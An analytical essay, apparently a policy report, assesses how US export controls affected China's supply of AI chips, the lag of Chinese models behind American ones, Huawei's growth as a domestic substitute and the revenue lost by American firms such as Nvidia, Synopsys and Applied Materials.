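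The effect was smaller in earlier years because Nvidia made fewer chips. If Nvidia supplied two-thirds of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, a 20–25% share of Nvidia's chips would have given China 2.6 million to 3.3 million H100-equivalents. China actually had about 1.1 million in Nvidia chips, including smuggled ones. The shortfall added in 2026 alone is larger than the total from all earlier years of the controls.

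This is only a rough guide. The 20–25% is a share of revenue, not computing power, and Nvidia's revenue before 2022 included far more gaming cards. American demand has also grown so fast that China's share would probably have fallen even without the controls. The four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank, while Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion over three years.

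At about $40,000 each, 20–25% of Nvidia's chips would cost $47 billion to $59 billion. Chinese companies could probably have paid for much of that, since they were willing to order over $35 billion of RTX Pro cards, which are much less useful for training.

American controls don't explain the whole shortfall either. Beijing kept out most of the H200s that Washington was ready to license, and Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 reached the mainland. If Beijing would have restricted imports to protect Huawei even without the controls, the shortfall estimate wrongly attributes some of the effects of Beijing's choices to Washington. The shortfall estimate also holds Chinese production at zero, although Huawei could still be ordering chips from TSMC if there were no controls.

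The general conclusion holds despite fairly large errors. China's share of Nvidia's output would have had to fall below about 8%, or 11% counting all the RTX Pro cards, for the controls to have made no difference to its total supply. That is possible, but the share would have had to drop by more than half.

### The lag of Chinese models

The simplest way to measure the lag between American and Chinese models is to find when an American model first reached a given score on a test, then count the months until a Chinese model matched it. The result depends on the test, and the method usually compares released models, so it misses any better unreleased ones.

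Recent estimates of China's lag are informed judgements more than precise measurements. In *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, November 2026), Dan Wang puts Chinese labs six to nine months behind. Brookings says "several months or more". Later that month, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months. The lag doesn't seem to be shrinking, though in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) RAND had expected China to match American models that year.

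China is further behind in computing power than in models. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If American capacity grew at the same rate, a country with a seventh as much has what the United States had about 20 months ago (log 7 ÷ log 3.3 = 1.6 years). Chinese models trail American ones by less than half that time, so Chinese labs must be making up much of the difference in other ways.

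One is efficiency, since researchers keep finding ways to reach the same result with less computation. If the computation needed fell threefold each year, a lab that matched an American model nine months later would need less than half as much computing power. A shortage of chips gives Chinese labs a strong reason to look for such savings. But American labs can use the same methods once someone publishes them, and they have more chips, so efficiency helps a follower keep up more than it helps it overtake.

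Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, also makes the effect of the controls hard to measure. A Chinese lab can train on an American model's answers to a large number of questions and get some of the benefit of the American company's chips without importing any. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation alongside export controls among the pressures on Chinese labs. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will therefore be hard to say how much the chip controls contributed, and if they catch up, that won't prove the controls failed.

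Total computing power also overstates what any one Chinese lab can use. Blablová and Rahman point out that dozens of developers share China's chip supply, in what Chinese state media call a "Hundred Model War". Beijing could reduce the lag without more chips by concentrating the existing supply in one or two companies.

The lag is a poor measure of how widely a country can use its models. For this reason, RAND's commentary argued that the American advantage in total computing power matters more than a close race on test scores. A lab with a tenth of the chips can serve far fewer customers or run far fewer automated researchers, even if its model is only six months behind. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI, though lower prices and weaker demand from businesses could explain part of the gap.

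### What Chinese companies say about shortages

McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint, including in its December 2025 paper on the V3.2 model. In January 2026, Chinese technology leaders played down expectations that China would soon overtake the United States, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026).

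Some other companies disagree. In August 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. In July 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan said that it no longer needed imported chips for large-scale training, as the newsletter China AI Dispatch reported.

Huawei's executive had an obvious reason to sound confident because Huawei sells chips, so the statement from Meituan, a buyer, is more interesting. Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. If the chips were Huawei 910Cs, the cluster had the rated computing power of about 38,000 H100s. That is enough to train a strong model, but far less than the more than 100,000 newer GPUs that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. Meituan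 may therefore have shown that Chinese chips can train a strong model, but not that China has enough of them.

Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Brookings notes that Chinese labs, especially startups, are short of capital as well as chips. When a lab complains about a lack of computing power, the reason may partly be that it can't afford more.

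Prices are harder to fake than statements, but high prices in China don't prove that the controls are working, because the rental price of an H200 also rose by a quarter worldwide during 2025. The difference between Chinese and foreign prices is a better measure. Buyers who pay smugglers 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price clearly can't get enough chips legally.

### Did the controls speed up Chinese substitutes?

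The main objection to the controls is that they pushed China to replace American chips sooner than it otherwise would have. Testing this means separating what Beijing already planned from what changed after October 2022.

China was trying to develop its own chips well before the October 2022 export controls. Blablová and Rahman write that its 2017 AI plan identified hardware as one of the weaknesses it had to fix to lead the field by 2030, and the government has since put very large sums into domestic chipmaking. The United States gave Beijing another reason to want its own chips when it added Huawei to the Entity List in 2019.

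But Chinese companies largely ignored the policy while they could buy from Nvidia, which had about 90% of the market before the controls. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that over 90% used Western hardware. The first of these reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips, iFLYTEK's Spark 3.5, came out in January 2024, fifteen months after the first controls.

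The change since then has been quick. Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share had dropped to 50%. By early 2026, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. Epoch AI attributes this to the pause in official Nvidia exports after Washington restricted the H20. In July 2026, investors valued Cambricon at more than a trillion yuan. The objection is right that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they had struggled to win.

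*Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, from the conservative think tank American Compass, replies that China already has the motive to catch up, and that American sales of chips or chipmaking equipment would supply the means. This is convincing about the Chinese government but less so about Chinese companies, because DeepSeek's return to Nvidia suggests that many would still avoid Huawei if they could.

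A better reply is that market share doesn't measure total supply. Huawei gained share mostly because Nvidia's legal sales collapsed, and Chinese chips have replaced only part of what China could otherwise have bought. China's designers together will make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, compared with the 4.6 million or more that China might have imported. Extra demand can't raise Huawei's output much while Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and SMIC lacks better chipmaking equipment. The objection would be much stronger if Washington had restricted chips but not equipment or HBM.

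The effect is already stronger for software, because new users help Huawei find and fix faults. Epoch AI thinks this cycle could make Huawei's systems improve faster than their specifications suggest, though the cycle is still at an early stage. Unlike chips, better software costs almost nothing to copy, so it would help every Huawei customer at once. It would also remain valuable if China later solved its manufacturing problems.

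### The cost to American companies

Nvidia's H20 sales fell by $4 billion in the quarter to July 2025, and it sold none of the chips in China. Its revenue from data-centre computing would otherwise have grown, but fell 1% to $33.8 billion. Nvidia recovered a little by selling about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, according to Geopolitechs.

A year later, Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue had reached $89 billion with almost no licensed sales to China. While parts are scarce, Nvidia can usually replace a lost Chinese order with one from elsewhere, so multiplying its current revenue by China's old share would greatly overstate the loss. Nvidia would lose much more if the shortage ended and it had chips it couldn't sell.

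Other American suppliers are less protected against lost Chinese sales. Synopsys has no limit on how many software licences it can sell, so losing a Chinese customer doesn't free up a licence for another buyer, and the revenue is lost. Applied Materials expected tighter rules to cost it $600 million in 2026.
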